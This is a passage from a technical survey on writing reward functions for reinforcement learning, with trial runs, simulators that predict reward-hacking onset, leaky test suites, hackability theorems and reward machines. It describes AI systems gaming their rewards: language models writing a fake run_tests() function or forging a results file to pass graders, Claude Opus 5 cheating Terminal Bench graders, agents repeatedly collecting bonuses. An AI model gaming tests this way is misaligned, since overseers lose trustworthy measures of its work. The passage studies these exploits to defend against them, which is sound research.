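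The entry for the task reward alone on Coordination Ring contains an error. The paper gives a return of 13 and 0.15 deliveries per episode, but each soup is worth 20, and everywhere else the return equals 20 times the number of deliveries, so 0.15 deliveries would give a return of 3. The paper also describes the increase to 7.65 deliveries as nearly twelvefold, but 7.65 is 51 times 0.15. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, which fits both the return and the twelvefold increase. The spread of 5 also looks wrong, because a mean of 13 requires a standard deviation of at least 9.5 if every episode's return is a multiple of 20.

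Selection also ignores anything that the task score leaves out. In Cramped Room, the second-generation program was selected because it had a higher return than the first, but its cooks made 0.75 invalid deliveries per episode, compared with 0.25 for the first. Invalid deliveries may not matter in this kitchen, but if they did, the designers would have to include them in the score.

### A rule for detecting hacking in a trial run

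A trial run can also provide information for repairing a program. Wang and colleagues train a policy for 500 episodes on each draft and apply two simple tests to the result:

- If the average reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2, the system reports reward hacking.
- If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it reports that the shaping is too weak.

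The language model receives the warning, the measurements and the old code, then revises the program. After at most three revisions, the system trains a new policy on the final program for 3,000 episodes. As the paper presents the algorithm, a third revision gets no trial run before this long run, and the system does not return to an earlier draft that scored better.

The hacking rule flags the agent that walked in circles, because that agent collected a lot of reward but rarely solved the puzzle. The rule misses the key program at λ = 0.1, because its policy exploits the bonus but still reaches the goal.

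A rule that detects reward hacking from a high average reward and a low success rate can also flag a sound program. Suppose a program gives a reward of 0.25 for the first pick-up of the key and 0.3 for opening the door. Partway through a trial, the agent does both in almost every episode but reaches the goal in only 10% of them. Its average reward is above 0.5 and its success rate is below 0.2, so the rule flags the program, even though the agent has learned two of the three steps.

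### Which part of the feedback helped

Revision greatly increased the success rate on two of the grid puzzles. To find out why, Wang and colleagues also tried several alternatives that required less computation. All figures below are averages over ten random seeds.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One generated program, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
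| Revision with measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Best of three programs, chosen by trial run | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with measurements and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with measurements, the list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Reward written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

When the model received only the measurements and a request for a better program, revision helped little on DoorKey and not at all on KeyCorridor. Adding a list of common faults, the same for every draft, raised KeyCorridor from 11.5% to 70.7% and seems to account for most of the improvement there. The warnings, the only text that depends on a diagnosis of the trial, added another 16 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −14 to 47 points, so they may have contributed nothing.

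Choosing the best of three independent programs also did well, without any written feedback. It used as many training episodes as revision, and the differences between the two methods were within the range of chance on both puzzles. On a third puzzle, UnlockPickup, both methods reached 24.3%.

Part of the gain on KeyCorridor may come from extra training. Revision with three trials uses 4,500 episodes, compared with 3,000 for a single program. When a single program was also trained for 4,500 episodes, its success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 31.2% to 54.8%. Its success rate on DoorKey stayed at about 58%, so extra training does not explain the DoorKey result.

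Results on KeyCorridor also varied widely between runs. The average was 86.7% and the median run succeeded every time, but one run reached only 19% and another 50%. On the other seven grid puzzles, revision helped less or not at all. In FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping reward, and on three harder puzzles every method stayed below 8%.

### False alarms

Wang and colleagues removed the tests one at a time and repeated the experiment with three seeds to see what each test contributed. Without the hacking rule, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey. They suggest that the rule had raised false alarms, which led the model to rewrite programs that already worked.

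That explanation is plausible, but three seeds are too few to establish it. The system has another test that looks for a learning plateau, but it requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it cannot produce a warning in a 500-episode trial. Removing this inactive test lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%. Since a change with no effect was followed by a 53-point drop, the 29-point rise may also be chance. A separate experiment points the other way. Lowering the rule's reward threshold to 0.3, which should produce more warnings, gave 74% on KeyCorridor, compared with 53% at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 48% at 1.0, though these differences are also within the noise.

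The evidence is much clearer for simulated running and hopping, which have no success condition. The software always recorded a success rate of zero for these tasks, even when the average episode reward was around 2,000. The rule therefore flagged every trial as hacking, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule on these tasks with one that compares the average return in the two halves of a trial and reports a decline or a lack of progress. This stopped the false alarms, but the revised programs still did not reliably beat unrevised ones. On the hopping task, the agent mostly needed more training, which diagnosing its reward could not provide. The standard reward reached a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600, while the revised programs reached only 472 after a final run of 1,000 episodes.

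### How many trials, and how long

A trial run ranks two reward programs reliably only if the difference between them is larger than the random variation between runs. Wang and colleagues measured this by training on five reward programs with five random seeds each. On DoorKey, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, so one run per candidate gives a fairly reliable ranking. The estimate was 50% on KeyCorridor and 7% on the hopping task. The intervals are wide, from 0% to 90% for KeyCorridor, but where the choice of program accounts for little of the variation, developers should repeat each trial with several seeds before rejecting a program.

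Longer trials also raised final success, which averaged 62% over three puzzles with trials of 300 episodes, 78% with 500 and 96% with 800. On DoorKey, one of the three runs with 300-episode trials ended with no success. These averages come from three seeds per puzzle, so the exact figures could change a lot, but a longer trial gives a slow-starting program more time to show progress.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

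Trial runs take much more compute when the agent is a language model. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to replace many of these runs with a simulation. Their system uses a few training runs on a small model to predict the onset of hacking in a larger one. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

The tasks are programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt tells the model that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution but does not show the function. The model can write its own version, and it gets full reward if its solution passes either that version or the real tests. Hidden tests let the researchers label each answer as correct, a hack or something else.

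In one comparison, the model that hacked more often before training reached the onset later, because the onset also depends on the rest of the training recipe, including the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. More answers can make the onset earlier, because they increase what Lyu and colleagues call exposure. A hack that the model tries 2% of the time has a 28% chance of appearing at least once among 16 answers and a 73% chance among 64.

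SimHack does not simulate the neural network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities for the problems in the batch, then updates the whole table. In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the answers just drawn, and a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The system estimates the strength of these effects from the small model's training runs. It then repeats the simulation with different random draws to get a range of likely onsets.

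Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five further runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had zero error for both methods, probably because no run reached the onset before training ended. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 12.9%.

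They also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. The comparison somewhat favors the new orderings, because two of the standard ones led to early hacking. One deliberately put the problems most prone to hacking first, and the other put easy problems first.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. So the simulation saves GPU time after a few recipes, if its other steps take little compute. In one of those steps, the researchers measured the larger model's starting behaviour by drawing 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers. That is roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of that model generates, although drawing them requires no training updates.

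SimHack predicts when a known exploit will spread, but it cannot find new exploits because someone must first write a detector that labels the hacks. The experiments cover two loopholes, and most of the measured accuracy comes from the one described here. The other loophole let the model pass by storing the answers to a few visible examples.

### Training on a leaky test suite

Ordinary test suites also have unintentional gaps. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such gaps affect training, using MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per problem. A program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones is a false positive, because a grader that uses only the original tests rewards it.

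Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems, using either the original tests or the added tests as the reward. Each reward had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

On problems outside the training set, the model trained with the added tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the model trained without them. The 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. At this scale, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did little measurable harm to the model's ability.

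A check that takes little compute predicted, before training, which problems would produce the most false positives. For each problem, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model, kept those that passed the original tests, and calculated what share of them failed the added tests. The rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives during training was 0.80. On problems where the check had found any such failures, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Fixing the tests for the worst 18 problems would remove about half of the false positives, so developers can use the check to decide which graders to repair first.

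The false positives did not become more common during training. New 800-step runs on two other model families also showed no increase, though for one family the experiment could easily have missed a rise of about four points. The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong answers. If correct and wrong programs for the same problem both pass, they get equal reward, so training does not favor the wrong ones.

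In the SimHack experiments, by contrast, hacks came to dominate. One likely reason for the difference is that a fake `run_tests()` works on every problem, so a model that learns it on one problem can use it on all the others. A program that happens to pass three weak tests for one MBPP problem is no help on the next. If that is right, developers should worry most about gaps that many tasks share, such as a results file the agent can write to. Zhang's results also come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a general trick that these did not.

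### When the task score is a proxy

Selecting rewards by task score works only as well as the score measures the intended behavior. For example, selecting by the benchmark's score would keep the reward that taught the simulated humanoid to kick its package to the goal.

Even a score that designers trust can have faults. Zhang used the MBPP+ tests to judge both groups of models, then examined all 2,821 false positives from the first model family. Only 47.6% contained verifiably wrong code, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. In other cases, the added tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem did not allow or ran out of time. An earlier version of the examination put the share at 68.8%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. Replacing a weak grader with a strict one can therefore mean accepting less wrong code but rejecting more correct code.

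A larger search makes a faulty task score more dangerous. Suppose 2% of generated reward programs produce a policy that exploits a flaw in the score, and such a policy always gets the highest score. The chance of selecting one of these programs is 15% with 8 candidates and over 99.9% with 400, as in a full Eureka search. Designers can reduce this risk by checking only the finalists with a separate measure, such as a person watching videos of the behaviour. If they use that measure to choose among hundreds of programs, it becomes part of the score, and programs can be selected for exploiting its flaws too.

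If the grader under test is also the only task score, a trial run can help find exploits only with hidden tests or human reviewers, because the reward would rise whether the agent fixed bugs or forged `results.json`.

### Exploits that a trial run does not reach

A trial can also end too soon to reveal an exploit. In the earlier example, an exploit that starts at 0.1% and doubles its odds with each update reaches only about 3% after five updates, so a five-update trial would make the program look sound. Similarly, in the SimHack experiments, any run that stops well before the exploit takes hold shows mostly honest behavior.

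Weak learners cause a similar error. A small model can stand in for a larger one if both can find the exploit, as both could with the fake `run_tests()`. If the small model never writes such a function, its runs won't show the exploit. Similarly, training a robot policy that cannot yet grasp an object won't show that the reward function gives reward for grasping it repeatedly.

A failed trial can even lead to a worse reward function. Suppose the agent in the key task rarely finds the key during its 500 episodes. Its average reward and success rate are close to zero, so by the diagnostic rules Wang and colleagues use, the shaping is too weak. The obvious revision is to raise the bonus for picking up the key from 0.5 to 1. In the longer training run that follows, the agent has time to find the key, and repeatedly dropping and retrieving it now earns about 29 instead of 14.5.

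## What a narrower interface costs and protects

Raising the pick-up bonus changes only one number in the reward program. A language model that may set only such numbers cannot invent a field or crash the training run, but it also cannot add the flag that would limit the bonus to the first pick-up. Developers face this trade-off when they decide how much of a reward program a language model may write.

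### Four widths of interface

At the narrow end, engineers write the whole program and leave blanks for numbers:

```python
def p(x, r_task):
    return A * x["picked_up_key"] + B * x["door_open"]
```

The language model chooses A and B. With limits on both, the program always runs and its output stays in range. But this template keeps the pick-up exploit and adds another, since the agent can open the door and stand beside it, collecting B at every step. The agent can collect these bonuses repeatedly for any positive values of A and B, so the language model can only make them small.

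A menu of finished checks is a slightly wider interface. It might include `first_key_pickup`, `first_door_opening` and `goal_reached`, and the language model chooses which to use and how much reward each gives. Engineers can test each check thoroughly, which benefits every later program that uses it. But if a new puzzle requires the agent to press a switch before taking the key, and nobody has written a check for that order, the language model cannot reward it.

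With a set of approved functions, the model can build the missing check from tested parts, but it can also combine those parts badly. For example, a program might use a correct distance function to reward every step towards the key without penalizing steps away from it, so the agent can earn reward by walking back and forth.

Free code allows any calculation that the sandbox permits.

| Interface | Errors it rules out | What it cannot express |
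|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a template | Invented fields, crashes, unsafe calls, new reward terms | Any term the engineers left out |
| Menu of checks | The same, plus faults that testing removed from the checks | Conditions that are not on the menu |
| Approved functions | Unsafe calls and direct access to raw variables | New kinds of measurement |
| Free code in a sandbox | Whatever the sandbox blocks | Anything that depends on missing inputs |

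None of the four interfaces rules out a badly chosen reward. An interface can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. A language model that writes only a potential can use any calculation inside it, but fixed code turns the result into a reward. The safe fragment for statistical models also leaves the author a lot of freedom while blocking one precisely defined exploit.

### Templates against free code

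The best-known template system is Language to Rewards, or L2R, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023. One language model fills in a written template describing how the robot should move. A second converts the description into calls to reward functions engineers wrote and sets their parameters, which places L2R between a template and a menu.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with their own version of L2R. They built L2R's reward functions from parts of the human-written rewards where possible, which gave it information Eureka did not have. Each system had five runs per task, with 16 programs per run for L2R and 16 per round for Eureka. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on tasks with many moving parts, such as those for robot hands. L2R also did worse when compared with Eureka after only its first round, when both systems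 had tried the same number of programs, so Eureka's larger search does not explain the whole gap.

Xie and colleagues adapted L2R too, because the original controlled robots by planning with a physics model instead of training a policy. Their version worked on only two tasks in one of their benchmarks, picking up a cube and lifting a cube, and it matched free code on both. It could not be used on tasks where the simulator represented an object, such as an office chair, as a cloud of points on its surface, because L2R's functions could describe an object only as a single point.

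Both comparisons used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and rebuilt L2R for a purpose it was not made for. Both measured task performance, so they cannot show whether the templates prevented any reward hacking.

Two other results from Eureka suggest which restrictions do the most harm. On several robot-hand tasks, Ma and colleagues started the system from a human-written reward. The resulting reward outperformed both the human one and Eureka's usual output on every task they tried, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. Eureka's programs also tended to correlate less with the human rewards on harder tasks. If these results generalize, limiting programs to a short list of variables may do little harm, while a template made from human-written formulas would exclude the most useful programs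 on the hardest tasks. The best Text2Touch programs used only a small share of the available variables, which is consistent with a short list doing little harm.

### Compiling only what code can check

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* applies a narrow interface to written answers. The system compiles its code checks from a restricted form that covers only properties such as length, counts, forbidden words and layout.

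A language model scores meaning and quality in two ways. It judges each item on a list of criteria written for that prompt, giving 1, 0.5 or 0, and the weighted average is s_r. It also gives the whole answer a mark out of ten, which becomes s_g after division by ten. The code score s_c is the share of code checks that the answer passes. The reward is

(s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α)

where α sets the weight of the overall mark. If a prompt has no checkable requirement, the formula becomes (s_r + αs_g) / (1 + α), and the whole reward comes from the language model.

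Suppose a prompt asks for a thank-you note of at most 100 words, and α is 1. A 250-word note that fails the length check but gets full marks on both language model scores earns (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A note within the limit that gets half marks on both model scores also earns 0.67, from (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/3. The code checks the length limit exactly, but high model scores can make up for failing it. During training, the system gradually reduces α. If α reached 0, the long note would earn 0.5 and the short one 0.75.

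The restricted form therefore removes some of the risk and shifts the rest elsewhere. Persuasive writing cannot change a word counter's result, but the counter enforces whatever limit the language model extracted, even if the model misread the prompt. An agent that learns to persuade the judge can also raise two of the three scores together, since the same model produces both. Gaia2's early verifier had the same weakness in its free-text fields.

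Adding the criteria and code checks makes a model more accurate at scoring ordinary answers. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a reward scores the best of several answers highest, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.0 alone and 85.1 as part of the full system. On the part that tests precise instructions, it rose from 61.8 to 71.0. The answers in the benchmark did not come from a model trained against that judge, so these results give little evidence of how well the reward would hold up under such training.

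Training also helped a 4-billion-parameter model, which gained 3.1 and 6.5 points on two benchmarks that use code to check whether instructions were followed, and 20.4 points on one where a language model grades creative writing. The first two gains are more convincing, because a model can raise its creative writing score either by writing better or by learning what the grader scores highly.

### Why a simplified reward can mislead

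A narrower interface often leaves part of the goal out of the reward. Suppose a coding agent decides whether to fix a bug and then, either way, whether to delete its debugging code. The designers value the fix at 2 and the clean-up at 1. Their menu of checks covers only the fix, so the reward program gives 1 for the fix and ignores the clean-up.

| Policy | Chance of fixing | Chance of cleaning up | Value to designers | Reward |
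|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only cleans up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only fixes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Does both | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sometimes fixes, never cleans up | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sometimes fixes, always cleans up | 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The first four policies are deterministic, and whenever the reward ranks one of them above another, the designers do too. The last two sample their choices, as language models normally do, and the reward ranks them in the opposite order from the designers.

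*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another under one function and a lower expected return under the other. It calls a reward trivial if every policy has the same expected return, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

If p is the chance of fixing the bug and q the chance of cleaning up, the designers' value is 2p + q and the reward is p. Lowering p by 0.01 and raising q by 0.03 increases the value by 0.01 and reduces the reward by 0.01. Almost any policy, even a very good one, can be changed this way. For any non-constant reward of the form ap + bq, some small change will raise the value and lower the reward unless a and b are both positive and a is exactly twice b.

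The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so two returns rise and fall together in every direction only if their weights match in this way. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. If a set of policies contains every small variation in the action probabilities of at least one policy, any two non-trivial, unhackable rewards on that set are equivalent.

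The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. The paper's abstract mentions only the case where one reward is constant, but the theorem also allows two equivalent rewards, such as a reward and its double. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds for policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and for policies that nearly always choose the same action, so training a policy well does not avoid the problem.

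For reward interfaces, the theorem implies that if the interface cannot express the designers' goal, or a reward equivalent to it, every non-trivial reward it can express is hackable. Widening the interface makes an unhackable reward possible but does not ensure that the language model writes one.

Potential-based shaping is an exception because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which leaves the policies in the same order. In the coding example, it could give credit soon after the fix and take it back at the end. But the task reward would still have to be 2 for the fix and 1 for the clean-up. Shaping makes that reward easier to learn from without simplifying it, so it cannot make up for a missing clean-up check.

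### Finite choices and tolerable errors

The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as ten finished robot controllers. For most such lists, some non-trivial reward is unhackable but not equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original condition for this result by excluding lists whose visit counts (the discounted totals for each action in each state) all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and a second reward can only rank the two policies as the first does, reverse that ranking or rate them equally.

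Even when a safe simplification exists, a particular one may not be safe. Skalse and colleagues use a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If the designers value all three rooms equally, a reward that omits one room is unhackable on the eight possible choices. A reward that omits two is hackable, because it scores cleaning the remaining room higher than cleaning the other two. Omitting rooms is safe here only if the omitted rooms are worth no more in total than any single remaining room.

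Even on large policy sets, a hackable reward may do little damage. In the coding example, an agent that earns the most reward always fixes the bug, so it gets at least 2 of the 3 points the designers care about. Under the original key program, the agent that earns the most reward never opens the door, yet the theorem puts both programs in the same category. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability does not guarantee hacking. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

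A bound on the possible loss, like the one for one-time bonuses, is therefore more useful to a developer than the verdict "hackable". But the bound depends on the menu. If cleaning up took time away from fixing bugs, a reward without a clean-up check would encourage the agent to stop cleaning up.

### Tasks that need more than the current state

Free code is also limited if it can read only the current state and action. Suppose a robot passes two trays, with one cup on each, and has to bring back exactly one cup. The reward program can read which tray the robot is at and whether the robot takes the cup, but not what the robot did at the previous tray.

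Call the rewards for taking and leaving the first cup T1 and L1, and those for the second T2 and L2. The designers want both correct choices to earn the highest return, M:

T1 + L2 = M and L1 + T2 = M

Adding these gives T1 + T2 + L1 + L2 = 2M. The returns for taking both cups (T1 + T2) and for taking neither (L1 + L2) therefore average M. Since these returns cannot exceed M, both must equal it. Every policy then earns the same return, so the reward cannot express the task. Discounting rescales the second pair of rewards but does not change the argument.

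This is a version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which proves that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind. Researchers call such a reward Markov, meaning that it ignores earlier history. In another of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid must keep moving in any one of the four directions. No Markov reward based on the agent's position makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

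The result applies to finite environments and policies that always make the same choice in the same state. It also depends on what counts as expressing a task. If the designers will accept one particular policy, such as taking the first cup and leaving the second, a Markov reward can make it optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm this for any single policy of this kind in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They prefer a stricter standard, in which the reward must order all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy.

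By that standard, several ordinary goals cannot be expressed as Markov rewards except in special cases. One is to reach a required level of safety and then go as fast as possible. A reward can only add safety and speed together with fixed weights, so enough extra speed will always compensate for some lost safety. Another is to avoid risk, as when designers might prefer a certain profit of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" is also hard to express as a reward, because it concerns what the agent could do, not what it does.

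Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. It compares how often acceptable and unacceptable policies visit each state, then solves a set of linear inequalities. Developers could use it on a grid puzzle before asking a language model for a reward, but not on a robot simulator with continuous positions.

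Their algorithm is efficient because the rewards can be any real numbers. When a template limits rewards to a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A template that worked in one kitchen or maze may therefore need to change for another.

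### Adding memory with a reward machine

The robot with the cups needs a program that remembers what it has taken. One option is a reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes as a finite state machine for specifying rewards. It has a few states, moves between them when certain events happen, and gives a reward for each move.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
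|---|---|---|---|
| No cups | Takes a cup | One cup | 0 |
| One cup | Takes a cup | Two cups | 0 |
| One cup | Reaches the end | Finished | 1 |
| No cups or two cups | Reaches the end | Failed | 0 |

Both correct policies now earn 1 and both wrong ones earn 0. The reward depends only on the current event and machine state, so it is Markov again once the machine state counts as part of the situation. Standard learning algorithms are designed for policies that also receive the machine state as input.

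A reward machine is also a fairly narrow interface, and developers can check its structure automatically. In the key task, the machine might give a reward of 0.2 when it moves from "never had the key" to "has had the key". Dropping the key does not return the machine to the first state, so the agent cannot get the bonus again. A badly written machine could return to the first state each time the agent drops the key, which would let the agent collect the bonus repeatedly. A static check can find this flaw by looking for positive rewards on loops. If no loop has one, the agent can receive each positive reward at most once, which limits the total.

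A finite machine has finite memory, so it cannot check that an agent returned as many tools as it borrowed unless the number has a known limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that ordinary machines also cannot represent rewards that vary at random. This restriction often helps validity checks because it rules out the noise that made the first kitchen program impossible to reproduce.

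Memory solves only some of the problems in the previous section. A program that records profit during an episode can give the square root of that profit as the reward at the end, which makes a guaranteed profit of 5 worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But if the safety requirement applies to the average over many episodes, the program can't check it from the record of a single episode. Designers could instead use several reward numbers and set a minimum for each. For the cups, one number could count cups taken and the other cups left, with a minimum of 1 for each. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. However, most learning algorithms are designed for a single reward number.

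### New errors in the events and the machine

The machine depends on a labelling function, which detects from the current observation whether an event has happened. This adds a second program to check. The machine can have the right structure and still fail if, for example, the label for "holding key" is also true for the spare key.

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a reward machine, its Python labelling functions and a short description of each state. A second model criticises the result, and a person may correct it. Agents trained with these machines solved KeyCorridor and two other long grid puzzles, on which agents with only the task reward made no progress. This comparison used three seeds and shows only that the extra rewards helped, since it did not test the machines against free-form reward code. In a separate test with up to ten tasks at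 once, policies did worse when they received the rewards without a description of the current machine state.

A wrong label does more damage in a program with memory than in one without. Suppose a labelling function wrongly reports "holding key" on 1% of steps. A program without memory gives a small undeserved reward and recovers at the next step, but a state machine moves on to the next stage and stays there. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 63%, so most failed episodes of that length would end with the machine in the wrong state.

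Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, reduce this problem when a vision-language model labels images. Their system keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of picking up the key at a given step. The model detects a real pick-up 95% of the time and reports a false one 1% of the time. After one positive report, the probability that the agent has the key is

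(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.66

If the pick-up is worth 1, the agent receives 0.66. If later images make the pick-up less likely, the expected reward falls and the agent loses part of what it received. The system also uses physical constraints, so a report that a drawer is open has no effect if the constraints imply that the drawer is still locked.

Parac and Ardon report higher success with their method than with other rewards based on vision-language models in all three test domains. But the method needs the labeller's error rates, which they estimate from recordings with correct labels. An agent in training may also reach camera angles where false reports are much more common than in those recordings, and the calculation would then give the labels too much weight.

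### Narrow menus or free code with heavy testing

The best argument for a narrow interface is that it protects even against exploits nobody has thought of, whereas tests and attacks cover only what somebody tried. Claude Opus 5 could still cheat most of the repaired Terminal Bench graders when it could read their code. A team can also examine a menu of 20 checks line by line, but could hardly do that for 14,000 separate graders. The case for a narrow interface is strongest when the language model that writes the reward also benefits from a high score, as in the likelihood-hacking experiments, because training then rewards it for finding gaps in the tests.

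The argument for free code is that a narrow interface may leave out the part of the reward that prevents an exploit. The key template with blanks for A and B is safe to run and easy to review, but nobody can repair it without changing the interface. Strict checks can also reject honest work that their authors did not foresee, as some repaired graders did. With free code, a developer who finds either fault can fix it in the program. But somebody has to find the fault first, ideally before thousands of training steps have reinforced it.

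Developers can restrict what a program may access without restricting what it may calculate. Blocking file access and listing the permitted variables has little downside if those variables are enough for the task. Fixed formulas have a larger downside, at least on the complex robot tasks where L2R fell behind. Memory is worth allowing even in a narrow interface, because many exploits come from rewarding the same event twice, and a program with memory can check for that.

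No experiment described so far varies how freely a language model may write rewards and also measures both task success and reward hacking. The closest is Zeng and colleagues' work on separate containers, which measured both honest success and cheating, but it restricted what the agent could pass to the grader rather than what the grader's author could write.

A direct test would give the same language model the same tasks under all four interfaces, with equal numbers of candidates and training runs. It would also need a separate measure, such as people watching videos, to identify exploits that the task score misses. When reporting results, the researchers would need to distinguish tasks that an interface could not express from tasks where training failed. Otherwise a template that is useless for half the tasks could appear to reduce reward hacking because its agents learned nothing on those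 tasks.
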